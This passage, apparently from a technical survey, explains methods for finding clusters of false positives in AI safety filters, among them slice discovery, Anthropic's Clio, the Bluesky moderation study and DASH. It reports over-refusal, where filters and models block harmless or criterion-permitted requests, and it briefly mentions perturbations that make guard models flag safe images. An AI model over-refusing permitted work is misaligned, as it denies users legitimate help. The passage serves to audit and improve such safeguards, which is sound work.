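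The one flagged landscape shows a picnic on a hillside. Suppose that, based on appearance and group size, it fits the landscape group 20 times better than the food group. With γ at 1, the flag shifts the odds towards food by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which is too little to move the picture. With γ at 10, the factor is 8¹⁰, or about a billion, and the picture moves to the food group. For the one unflagged food picture, the odds shift towards landscapes by a factor of (0.9/0.2)¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. If that picture moves too, the "food" group contains five images, all flagged. Its FPR appears to be 100%, although the filter flags only 80% of the food pictures.

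Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers and can favour one group over another by enormous factors, so a γ of 10 is less drastic in practice than it looks here, but the distortion remains. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returned only the other 10% would make it seem that the classifier always fails on such pictures. The returned group is therefore best used as a hint about what to measure. The developer still has to work out what the images have in common and then calculate the FPR for all harmless images of that kind.

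Another option is to cluster only the mistakes, then bring back the other images to calculate error rates. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) adapted Domino to chest X-rays and tried clustering only the misclassified images within each class. Precision more than doubled for nearly every type of embedding, but this was a single preliminary run. Qu and colleagues could calculate a false-positive rate for each of their clusters of false positives by counting how many correctly passed images resemble it.

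Liu and colleagues also combined the image embeddings with embeddings of text about each X-ray. In one test, the classifier failed on X-rays taken from the side, and the accompanying data recorded the viewing angle. Adding these data raised precision-at-10, the share of a group's ten most typical images that belong to the planted slice, from 0.62 to 0.76. For a generative AI service, the user's prompt could serve a similar purpose, since it often names the picture's subject and style.

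### Other ways to decide which images belong together

Domino treats images as similar if CLIP places them close together. Plumb and colleagues' method, **PlaneSpot**, instead uses the classifier's own internal representation of each image. It reduces this representation to two coordinates, adds the classifier's confidence as a third, and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters to the resulting points. PlaneSpot works on one true class at a time, so a developer can run it unmodified on safe images.

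PlaneSpot ranks clusters by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A cluster of 100 images with 30 false positives scores 0.3 × 30 = 9, while a cluster of three images, all false positives, scores 1 × 3 = 3. Ranking by error rate alone would put the three-image cluster first, although its errors could easily be a coincidence.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* that mistakes belong together if they are "wrong for the same reason", and they look for that reason in the training data. A training image's influence on a test image is the estimated change in the test image's error if the developer removed the training image and retrained the classifier. Their method, **InfEmbed**, gives every image a short list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two images' lists is the influence of one on the other. It then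 groups the test images using these lists and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified case that uses only the classifier's last layer. If the filter gives two harmless images "unsafe" probabilities *s* and *s*′ and represents them internally as *x* and *x*′, their similarity in this case is 2*ss*′(*x* · *x*′). An image that the filter confidently passes has a probability near zero, so it has little similarity to any other image. False positives have high probabilities, so the method would group them together when the filter represents them in similar ways.

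InfEmbed can group images that look quite different. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it put misclassified images of vine snakes and analogue clocks in the same group. The training images most responsible for these errors all showed a clock hand, which the classifier evidently confused with a thin snake. In a collection of news articles, it found a group of 139, mostly labelled "science and technology", that the classifier called "business". They were about technology companies, and Wang and colleagues think the labels may have been wrong. With a safety filter, a coherent group of "harmless" images with a very high flag rate may likewise consist of real violations that the reference judge missed.

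A variant of InfEmbed lets the developer set a minimum size and a maximum accuracy for the groups it looks for. Wang and colleagues asked for groups of at least 25 ImageNet pictures with an accuracy of at most 40%, and the algorithm kept splitting the data until it had found 25 such groups. This suits a developer who knows which FPR would be unacceptable but not how many clusters to expect. But the method needs the classifier's internal gradients and its training data, so outside auditors can rarely use it.

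Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, start by linking each image to its ten nearest neighbours in the embedding. The **manifold compactness** of a slice is the average number of links per image that lead to other members of the slice. Their algorithm, MCSD, gives every image a weight *w*ᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*w*ⱼ*q*ᵢⱼ.

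Here *l*ᵢ is the classifier's loss on image *i*, which is large when a filter gives a harmless image a high "unsafe" score. *q*ᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. λ sets the importance of compactness. The developer decides in advance what share of the dataset the slice may take up. MCSD returns one slice at a time, so the developer finds another by removing the first and running MCSD again.

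**CB-SLICE**, by Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), requires a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then works out the label from those concepts alone. In a safety filter, the concepts might include "bare skin", "weapon" and "child". CB-SLICE finds the concepts that most affect the verdicts on misclassified images, then clusters those images by the model's scores for those concepts. In one test, it found a group of land birds that the model had mistaken for water birds, largely because the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds.

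CB-SLICE's explanation comes from the classifier's own reasoning steps, so it should be more reliable than a caption added afterwards. When Konforti and colleagues ran Domino's description step on a slice of women's faces, the words it produced included "man". However, somebody has to choose CB-SLICE's concepts, label images with them and train the model. If no concept covers vintage photographs, for example, CB-SLICE can't name them as the problem.

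In the most recent alternative to clustering, *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple, 2025), a language model proposes descriptions of images on which a classifier might fail. A vision-language model then scores how well each image fits each description, and the method keeps a description if errors become more common as the fit improves. The team developed it for object detectors, where a false positive is a reported object that is not there. For these errors, its precision-at-10 was 0.64, compared with 0.51 for HiBug2, which searches through combinations of tags.

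This approach produces readable descriptions, and 74% of its 102 descriptions matched a real error slice. But most of its success came from the language model's general knowledge. Descriptions based on that knowledge alone reached a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on the images alone and 0.73 for those based on both. A language model could easily suggest that a filter might flag swimwear, but it would be less likely to suggest doughnuts, which Leu and colleagues found among the Stable Diffusion filter's false positives.

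### How the methods compare

The most relevant results come from Yu and colleagues, who ran four methods on one true class at a time. When that class is the negative one, every error is a false positive. They tested one classifier that recognised blond hair in photographs of celebrities and another that recognised toxic online comments. Each method returned a slice of the same size, and Yu and colleagues measured the error rates on data the methods had not searched. The fourth method, Spotlight, looks for a region of the embedding where errors are concentrated. The table shows their accuracy figures converted into false-positive rates, in per cent.

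| Slice returned by | Other hair called blond | Non-toxic comments called toxic |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole class, for comparison | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Spotlight | 34.1 | 9.0 |
| Domino | 17.9 | 12.1 |
| PlaneSpot | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| MCSD | 24.3 | 39.2 |

Classifying comments is the closest task here to a safety filter's work, and only MCSD found a clear false-positive cluster in them. The classifier did barely worse than average on Domino's slice and better than average on PlaneSpot's. Yu and colleagues don't interpret MCSD's cluster in their main discussion, which deals with the toxic comments that the classifier missed. A developer would still have to read the comments in the cluster to learn what they have in common.

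In the photographs, MCSD's slice consisted of women in pictures with a twentieth-century look, so this false-positive cluster depended partly on photographic style. Spotlight's slice had a higher FPR but was less compact, which usually makes the common theme harder to see. Domino's slice contained women with brown hair and some mislabelled blond women. Each method took at most three minutes on about 17,000 photographs, so computing time is not an obstacle at this scale.

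No method consistently performs best in tests with planted slices. Yu and colleagues measured precision-at-10 on 886 of the settings that Eyuboglu's team created. Plumb and colleagues measured how many planted slices each method covered, first in synthetic pictures of simple shapes and then in COCO photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Irrelevant attribute | Rare slice | Wrong labels | Synthetic shapes | COCO |
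|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 | 79 | 14 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 | 64 | 38 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 | 88 | 48 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 | – | – |

PlaneSpot comes last in the first three columns and first in the other two. This may be partly because the tests measure different things. A method can do well on precision-at-10 by finding ten typical members of a slice, whereas Plumb and colleagues required it to cover at least 80% of a slice of synthetic pictures, or half of a slice of photographs. They also found that the choice of settings strongly affected several methods, and in practice a developer has no planted slices to tune those settings on.

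The newer methods also beat Domino in their inventors' tests. On photographs, InfEmbed's precision was 0.65 against Domino's 0.40 for rare slices, 0.55 against 0.45 for irrelevant attributes, and 0.67 against 0.60 for wrong labels. With jointly trained concept models, CB-SLICE scored 0.84 against Domino's 0.64 on celebrity faces and 0.91 against 0.86 on cats and dogs. Nearly every paper finds that its own method is best, so these margins are probably somewhat inflated.

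Two of Plumb and colleagues' findings are more useful for auditing a filter because they hold for most of the methods and in both kinds of picture. Slices were harder to find when more of them were planted, often because the methods merged several into one group. More specific slices, such as "elephants with people" instead of "zebras", were also harder to find. Auditors are likely to face both difficulties with real filters, such as the one in Stable Diffusion.

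### Asking a person along the way

With the methods above, a person looks at the groups only after the algorithm has finished. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) involve a person from the start and test the idea on toxicity classification. The person first marks a few comments as inside or outside a slice. A program trains a simple classifier on these labels, then picks another comment for the person to label. It adds the new label to its training data and repeats the process until the person has labelled a set number of comments.

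For a safety filter, the first examples could come from complaints. A developer who saw the refused request for a mallet could mark it as part of a possible "hand tools" slice. The program would then present requests involving a hammer, a chisel and perhaps a cricket bat, and the developer's labels would determine where the slice ends.

Zhang and colleagues used the Jigsaw collection of online comments, which already had labels for several slices, so they could count how many answers the program needed. Some slices were based on the people mentioned, such as women or Christians, and others on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" or "sad". They tried representing each comment with the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model, and with a sparse version of these activations that researchers use to isolate individual features.

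They also compared ways of choosing the next question. The best was to ask about comments on which the slice classifier was least certain. This worked better than picking comments at random or choosing them to be as varied as possible. For the "disagree" slice, the results were:

| Representation | Slice classifier | Best accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary activations | Small neural network | 85.8% | 250 of 12,504 |
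| Ordinary activations | Linear classifier | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| Sparse activations | Small neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 of 12,416 |
| Sparse activations | Linear classifier | 83.0% | 1,000 |

The best set-up needed only 2% of the available labels. At ten seconds per comment, labelling would take about 42 minutes instead of 35 hours. But this set-up needed careful tuning, which is difficult with few labels. The linear classifier with sparse activations needed little tuning and only about 8% of the labels.

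How much effort a developer would save depends on the slice. A few hundred answers were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians with high accuracy, probably because such comments share obvious words. With a linear classifier, recognition of "disagree" and "sad" comments barely improved in the first thousand answers. A slice like "hand tools" should be among the easier cases, while "pictures that look slightly suggestive" could be as hard as "disagree".

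Accuracy is also a lenient measure here. If four in five comments lay outside the slice, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%, not far below the figures in the table. The experiment also tested only whether the program could recognise members of a slice that people had already defined, not whether a toxicity filter made more mistakes on them. Active slice discovery is therefore a low-effort way to follow up a suspicion, but a developer would still need another method, or a complaint, to raise one.

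### What the evaluation set must already contain

Slice-discovery algorithms cannot find a slice that is missing from the data. Wang and colleagues list this as a major limitation of InfEmbed, and the Apple team makes the same point about error slice discovery in general. To find clusters of false positives, the developer needs a set of images that a reference judge has found harmless, with enough members of the unknown slice for the algorithm to detect a pattern.

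Results on Waterbirds, a standard test set, suggest how much this matters. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to fail when bird and background don't match. Domino's precision-at-10 is 1.00 in the Apple team's comparison but only 0.53 to 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues'. The two set-ups may have differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Konforti and colleagues replaced the official validation images with a sample of the training images, in which mismatched pictures are less common.

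Liu and colleagues saw a similar effect with X-rays. The failing group made up 20% of their test images, already a large share, yet more than half of the runs with some embeddings and wrongly labelled training data produced no valid group. Raising the share to 30% improved the results for every embedding.

False-positive clusters in real traffic can be far smaller. In the worked example, the portraits made up 0.2% of harmless images. A sample of 10,000 harmless images would contain about 20 of these portraits, and the filter would flag six of them, along with about 94 other images. If MCSD returned a slice of 1% of the sample, or 100 images, at least 80 would be other images. The developer would need a random sample of about 167,000 harmless images to collect 100 wrongly flagged portraits, and someone would first have to judge that each image was harmless.

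## What does clustering a filter's live traffic reveal?

Slice discovery needs a reference judge's verdict on every item, and few companies have such verdicts for their own traffic. A busy service may have millions of flagged items and no true labels. Language models can do much of the reading instead. One model summarises each item in a sentence or two, another turns the summaries into embeddings, a clustering algorithm groups the similar ones, and a language model names each group. For each group, the developer then checks what share of the items the filter flagged and how harmful a reference judge, usually another model, rates them. A group with many flags and little apparent harm may be a false-positive cluster.

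Anthropic, which develops the Claude chat models, has published a detailed account of this approach. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. The company has called the tool Anthropic Insights since August 2026, according to an update to the blog post that announced it (Anthropic, *Clio*, 2024).

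### How Clio sorts conversations

Clio starts by extracting facets, which are single attributes of a conversation. A program can compute simple ones, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" Claude must answer in at most two sentences and leave out names and other identifying details.

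An embedding model turns each answer into 768 numbers, and k-means sorts the answers into *k* groups. K-means starts with *k* centre points, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Tamkin and colleagues say that *k* can reach many thousands, but they keep the exact values secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. The clustering doesn't use the filter's flags, much as in Domino with γ set to zero, so a flag can't put a conversation in a group where it doesn't belong.

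To name a cluster, Claude reads 50 summaries from inside it and the 50 nearest ones from outside, then writes a title and a short description that fit only the cluster. Claude then proposes broader categories, assigns each cluster to one of them, and repeats this until a short list of top-level categories remains. An analyst can start at "Writing assistance" and work down to "Assistance writing a dark comedy". They can also colour a map of the clusters by another facet or by the safety classifiers' scores.

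Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic chats in 15 languages, generated from 20 known topics. Clio formed its own small clusters, and Claude then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. This put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of deliberately concerning chats, the figure was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects, which they think also made the synthetic chats worse. A filter's flagged traffic probably looks more like the concerning set, so 84% is the better guide here. Both figures measure only how well Clio sorts chats by topic, not whether it can tell harmful chats from harmless ones.

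### Where the filter and the second model disagreed

To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 500,000 conversations from two weeks in late 2024. Claude gave each conversation a concern score from 1 (completely benign, such as a chat about favourite books) to 5 (such as an explicit threat of violence). The main text names Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scorer, but the appendix says Clio extracts its facets with Claude 3 Haiku, a cheaper model, so it is unclear how capable the scorer was.

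They then compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That leaves about half of the variation in flag rates unexplained (0.71² ≈ 0.5). They also clustered the flagged conversations alone and looked for clusters with low average concern. Four kinds of conversation stood out as probable false positives:

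| Conversations flagged despite low concern | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Advice on résumés and job applications | They contain personal details, as do attempts to track or target people, which the policy bans |
| Programming questions related to security or networking | They can look like hacking attempts |
| Combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons | None, but an invented example is full of attacks and damage |
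| Choosing profile pictures and headshots | None |

These explanations are conjecture. The paper says only that personal information "may" explain the résumé flags, although the blog post presents it as the cause. Neither describes a test, such as deleting the personal details from some résumés and rerunning the classifiers.

Still, the list shows the value of grouping traffic without choosing the groups first. An auditor who compared flag rates by gender, age and skin tone would never have found the game statistics. It is harder to say how serious these clusters were. Tamkin and colleagues give flag rates for two clusters that the classifiers flagged too rarely (60% and 31%) but none for the four in the table. They also left every cluster with an average concern score below 1.75 out of their published plot to make it easier to read, and that range is where the most clearly harmless clusters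 would be.

Averages can also hide false positives. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 questions about network security, of which 100 are harmful, and two filters each flag 100 questions:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful questions flagged | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless questions flagged | 0 | 100 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 11.1% |

Filter A is perfect and Filter B is wrong every time it flags something, but both would appear at the same point on a plot of average concern against flag rate. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing the filter's and the judge's verdicts on each conversation. For example, the developer can take the conversations in a cluster that the judge scored 1 or 2 and calculate the share that the filter flagged.

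### When the judge makes the filter's mistakes

Even this calculation depends on the judge. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as the truth, citing a check on 200 conversations, half drawn at random and half from flagged traffic. Claude's scores and the human scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. The mixture probably made a high correlation easier to reach, because a judge could do well just by ranking most of the flagged conversations above most of the random ones. The paper gives no separate result for flagged conversations that people consider harmless, which are the important cases for finding false positives.

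A judge can make many mistakes without spoiling the measurement, as long as they aren't the same mistakes the filter makes. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 harmless conversations. The filter flags 300 of them, so its true FPR is 30%. The judge also wrongly calls 300 of the 1,000 harmful, which leaves 700 that count as harmless.

| Conversations that both get wrong | Flagged among the remaining 700 | Measured FPR |
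|---|---:|---:|
| 90 (as expected if the errors are unrelated) | 210 | 30.0% |
| 240 | 60 | 8.6% |
| 300 | 0 | 0.0% |

In the last row, the false-positive cluster disappears and the filter and the judge agree perfectly, so a high correlation between them is not good evidence that either is right. Some of the 0.71 correlation could come from errors that Claude and the classifiers share.

Some evidence suggests that language models make related mistakes. For *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025), Wang, Yu and colleagues collected short, harmless online comments that GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.1 8B had called toxic. They asked each model who had probably written the comment and in what situation, then measured which topics were stronger in the imagined scene than in the comment. The pattern was similar in all three models, although Llama comes from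 a different company than the other two. Debate, conspiracy theories and politics were more strongly linked to the false positives than to comments the models had correctly passed.

To test whether such topics affect the verdict, Wang and colleagues then put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. An introduction that mentioned Republicans raised the FPR of all three models by 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points compared with a neutral one. The effect is small, and the models could show similar topic patterns without wrongly flagging the same comments. But the similarity makes it risky to assume that a judge from another company will make unrelated errors.

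Claude's descriptions also tend to make conversations sound worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the prompts favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". This tendency helps analysts find abuse but makes false positives harder to spot, because a cluster of harmless legal questions with that name would look correctly flagged.

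Another weakness of the concern score is that it doesn't measure whether a conversation breaks the policy. The prompt tells the judge to rate how "concerning or potentially harmful" the conversation is. Anthropic's policy at the time banned using Claude for political campaigning, so a classifier would have been right to flag a request for a cheerful campaign leaflet. If the judge found the leaflet harmless, this correct flag would look like a false positive.

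Giving the judge the written policy should help, but models don't always follow the criterion they are given. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), some models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures even though the criterion in that test allowed them.

The best safeguard is for people to read a few conversations from each of the clusters with the highest flag rates, including conversations the judge labels harmful, because any errors the judge shares with the filter would be among them. Reading 20 from each of the 50 most-flagged clusters would total 1,000 conversations, which a small team could manage.

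### What the summaries and clusters leave out

Clio groups conversations by their summaries, which can omit whatever set off the filter. If personal details trigger the résumé flags, the summaries won't show it, because Claude has instructions to remove such details. The résumés still cluster together because they share a topic. If a filter instead reacted to a particular surname or odd formatting, the affected conversations could scatter across hundreds of topics, with only a few in each.

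Long conversations cause a related problem. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics, but Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster. Tamkin and colleagues checked the summaries by hand and found that 96% were accurate. In most of the inaccurate ones, Claude had left out some requests from a long conversation, usually keeping the more harmful ones. Such a summary could easily omit a harmless request that had wrongly triggered the filter.

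Cluster names can be too broad to be useful. In the synthetic test, Clio put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Rare patterns may not get a cluster at all, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that something is absent. The clusters also change between runs on the same data. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to measure how common something is with a fixed question and to use the clusters only to interpret the results. After finding the game statistics, for example, a developer could ask Claude whether each conversation contains them and calculate the FPR for all the harmless ones that do.

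Privacy rules limit the search further. In its ordinary research runs, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, which would remove a small false-positive cluster. Claude also removes any cluster whose description contains private information. In Anthropic's own privacy test on 5,000 conversations, information that could identify a person or small group appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions.

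Anthropic uses "a different version" of Clio for safety work, according to *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these runs skip the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic dropped these protections so that it could act against abusers, but the change also makes small groups of wrongly flagged users easier to find. Those users lose some privacy even though they have broken no rule.

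Keeping conversations private makes mistakes harder to notice. In 2026, three outside research groups each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations without having access to them. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that some questions worked well on a public set of chats but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one group's results for an entire question because it suspected poor wording had made the descriptions misleading.

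A developer can fix a cluster of false positives without training on users' conversations. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, quotes Anthropic staff as saying they reduce Claude's refusals by looking at the topics and then hiring people, or using models, to produce new examples. The same approach should work for a classifier's false positives.

### From chats to images

A developer can adapt this pipeline to images in two ways. The first is to have a vision-language model caption each image, then run the text pipeline on the captions. This makes the clusters easy to name, but a caption such as "a woman at a table" would lose the lighting, the style and anything else the model didn't mention. The second is to embed the images directly, which keeps more of the visual detail, and have a model name each cluster from a sample of its images.

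*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) embeds images directly, although it analyses object detectors and has true labels. A detector draws a box around each object it recognises, so a box in the wrong place also counts as a false positive. VISLIX crops each mistake twice, the second time at double the size to include the surroundings, and joins the two embeddings. A safety filter usually classifies the whole picture, so its developer could skip the cropping.

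The UMAP algorithm then compresses each embedding to ten numbers while keeping neighbours close together. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, picks out the dense groups and leaves isolated mistakes unassigned, whereas k-means would force every mistake into a group. Finally, VISLIX adds the correct detections that lie close to each group to calculate how often the detector is correct in that region.

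VISLIX found 13 clusters for a car detector that had produced 186 false positives and missed 209 cars. One cluster consisted of airport scenes in which the detector had mistaken trucks and aircraft for cars. In another, which involved motorcycles, only 12% of the detections were correct. An engineer who tried the tool noticed that some "false positives" were real cars that the labeller had missed. For a person detector, HDBSCAN did not mark a cluster of pictures of people with horses, but an engineer found it by spotting a dense patch on the map.

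VISLIX also has language models explain each cluster, and these explanations can be wrong. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues think it more likely that the detector had found only part of a real dog, or that the towels and pillows were in the way. The clusters were still useful for repairs. Yan and colleagues gave the person detector one more round of training on images that resembled eight of its clusters, and its average precision rose from 75.4% to between 78% and 79%. An extra round on the original images instead lowered it to 72.7%.

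No AI laboratory or platform appears to have published this kind of analysis for false positives in its own image traffic, though some may do it privately. Even Clio's profile-picture cluster consists of conversations about choosing a picture rather than images. The nearest equivalent is a study by outside researchers, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). They could study a working filter because the social network Bluesky makes its moderation labels public. A commercial classifier scores the images, and fixed rules turn the scores into labels such as "porn" or "self-harm".

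Singh and colleagues embedded the text, images and video frames of each labelled post together, clustered the posts with UMAP and HDBSCAN, and had a vision-language model name the clusters. One cluster of posts labelled "self-harm" centred on an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which people had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Each cluster had to contain at least 139 posts, so the filter probably made this mistake more than a hundred times. The photograph doesn't show self-harm, but whether this counts as a false positive depends on the policy, because the photograph could fall under Bluesky's label for "potentially disturbing media", which carries the same default warning.

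This was an unusual find, because most clusters described real violations. Singh and colleagues judged 555 automatically labelled posts themselves and agreed with the filter that 90% were unsafe. They found other kinds of false alarm, such as film stills, album covers and body art that resembled wounds, by reading 50 of the posts where they disagreed with Bluesky. They clustered only labelled posts, so they could not calculate what share of similar harmless posts the filter had flagged.

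The clustering was unlikely to reveal small groups of posts. For the "porn" label, Singh and colleagues clustered a sample of 300,000 posts and set the minimum cluster size at 4,815, or 1.6% of the sample. That corresponds to about 118,000 of the 7.4 million posts with that label in their data, so a group of 50,000 wrongly labelled holiday photographs, for example, would not have formed its own cluster. HDBSCAN also left 53% of the sample unclustered.

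Developers could avoid some of these problems by using Bluesky's data. The service withdrew 206,724 of its labels on posts, and Singh and colleagues think many of these reversals followed user complaints. A developer who clustered only the withdrawn labels would have far fewer real violations to sort through and would no longer depend on a model as the judge. The results would still be skewed towards the kinds of people who complain.

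## How can a search reach images the developer does not have?

If a filter wrongly flags photographs of beekeepers and the developer has collected none, neither slice discovery nor clustering will find the problem. Collecting more images at random is slow, especially when false positives are rare. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a new guard model flagged between 0.11% and 0.60% of harmless multimodal requests on average. At those rates, 10,000 harmless requests would yield only 11 to 60 false positives, which may be too few to show a pattern.

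Editing an existing image, as in *SafetyPairs*, requires a suitable image to start from. A developer can instead search a huge web collection for images that the filter is likely to get wrong, or generate such images.

### Retrieval with a person as the judge

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, an early tool of this kind that searches LAION's five billion web images. The user types a description, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves the images with the closest CLIP embeddings. It then runs the model under test on those images, and the user marks some of the results as right or wrong. The next search combines the embedding of the description with those of up to three retrieved images, preferably failures, so each round moves closer to images that the model gets wrong. A language model suggests further descriptions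 to try.

In a 40-person study, participants found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision as with a plain search of the same collection. For example, they found that Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. In a separate comparison, AdaVision's groups had failure rates two to three times as high as Domino's.

### How DASH automates the search

In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) replaced the human judge with an object detector. They looked for images in which a vision-language model reports an object that isn't there. For example, they asked the model "Can you see a leopard in this image?" and counted a "yes" as a false positive if the image contained no leopard. This task differs from safety filtering, but the error is similar because in both cases the model reports something that is absent.

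To start the search, the language model Llama 3.1 70B writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might cause a model to falsely detect the object. The descriptions must not mention the object or any of its parts. For a fire engine, one example is "Firefighters conducting a training drill." DASH-LLM, the simpler version of the method, uses these descriptions directly as search queries.

The other version, DASH-OPT, turns each description into an image tailored to the model under test. It uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture from random noise and an encoded prompt. Write *C* for these inputs and *g*(*C*) for the resulting picture. DASH-OPT adjusts *C* to minimise

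−log *p*ᵥₗₘ("yes" | *g*(*C*)) − log(1 − *p*_det(object | *g*(*C*))).

The first term shrinks as the tested model becomes more confident that the object is present. The second grows if the object detector, OWLv2, also detects it. Without the second term, if the object is a leopard, the easiest solution would be to draw one. In one case, the process started from a description of cracks in a rock and ended with a picture of beads in which PaliGemma, one of the tested models, detected a leopard.

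Changing the generator's inputs instead of individual pixels helps keep the image natural. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, made guard models flag safe images by altering pixels imperceptibly, but such errors reveal little about which ordinary images the models wrongly flag.

DASH then looks for real images that cause the same error. For each query, it retrieves 20 images from ReLAION-5B, a re-release of LAION's collection with additional safety fixes. It discards any image in which the detector's confidence that the object is present exceeds 10%. It keeps the remaining images only if the tested model answers "yes" for them.

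One photograph of beads that the model misclassifies could be an isolated error. DASH therefore retrieves 50 neighbours of each remaining image and applies both tests again. If the model also gets many of the neighbours wrong, the error is probably systematic. DASH skips near-duplicates, because 50 copies of one photograph would otherwise look like a cluster. Finally, it merges groups of similar images by agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly joins the two most similar groups until no pair is similar enough.

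Optimising one query for PaliGemma takes about 50 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, 50 queries for each of 380 objects would take about 11 days on one processor, which is practical for a company that runs a large image service.

### Guesses compared with optimised queries

Augustin and colleagues searched for 380 kinds of object with PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, which differ in their language model.

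| Tested model | Clusters, DASH-LLM | Clusters, DASH-OPT | Images, DASH-LLM | Images, DASH-OPT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PaliGemma | 1,892 | 3,895 | 99,300 | 221,700 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 3,632 | 4,632 | 162,400 | 252,000 |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 2,001 | 3,229 | 78,500 | 133,800 |

The total is more than 19,000 clusters and about 950,000 images. The clusters can overlap between models and between the two versions of DASH, so the number of distinct problems is smaller.

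DASH-OPT found more clusters for every model, and they were less predictable. The language model's guesses led to sensible associations, such as sheet music for "cello" and police water cannon for "fireboat". For LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna and the object "dam", DASH-LLM found four clusters, mostly of waterfalls and water surfaces, while DASH-OPT found ten, including cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. A developer would probably not think to test those, or the doughnuts that set off the Stable Diffusion filter.

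The size of the collection also mattered. PaliGemma mistook baobab trees for sausages and colourful wellington boots for apples. Augustin and colleagues searched COCO and Objects365, which has 1.7 million images, for the most similar pictures, but none of those pictures caused these errors.

DASH discards the neighbours that the model gets right, so the sizes of its clusters are not error rates. To measure a false-positive rate, a developer would have to keep those neighbours. If 40 of an image's 50 neighbours were harmless and the filter flagged 12 of those 40, the local false-positive rate would be 30%.

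DASH's results also depend on the detector. Augustin and colleagues checked ten images per object from PaliGemma's DASH-OPT results and found that 5.2% actually contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. That is fairly accurate for an automatic search, but most of the errors came from a few objects. For example, the detector did not count vans and trucks as cars, so a cluster of supposed false positives for "car" could consist of correct answers.

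### Do the finds carry over, and can they repair the model?

Augustin and colleagues tested whether the images also caused errors in models that DASH had not searched. On average, the error rate was 60% for a model with a CLIP image encoder and 43% for an otherwise identical model with a different encoder. The rate was 19% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL, 18% for the 72-billion-parameter version, and 11% for Llama 3.2. A developer who replaces a filter could therefore reuse the images already found as tests, but would need a new search to find the new filter's own clusters.

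The wording of the question also mattered for one model, PaliGemma. It answered "yes" to about 72% of its own DASH images on average across 11 wordings, but to only 31% when the question resembled one from its training. A guard model might likewise do well with a familiar version of a policy and badly with a paraphrase.

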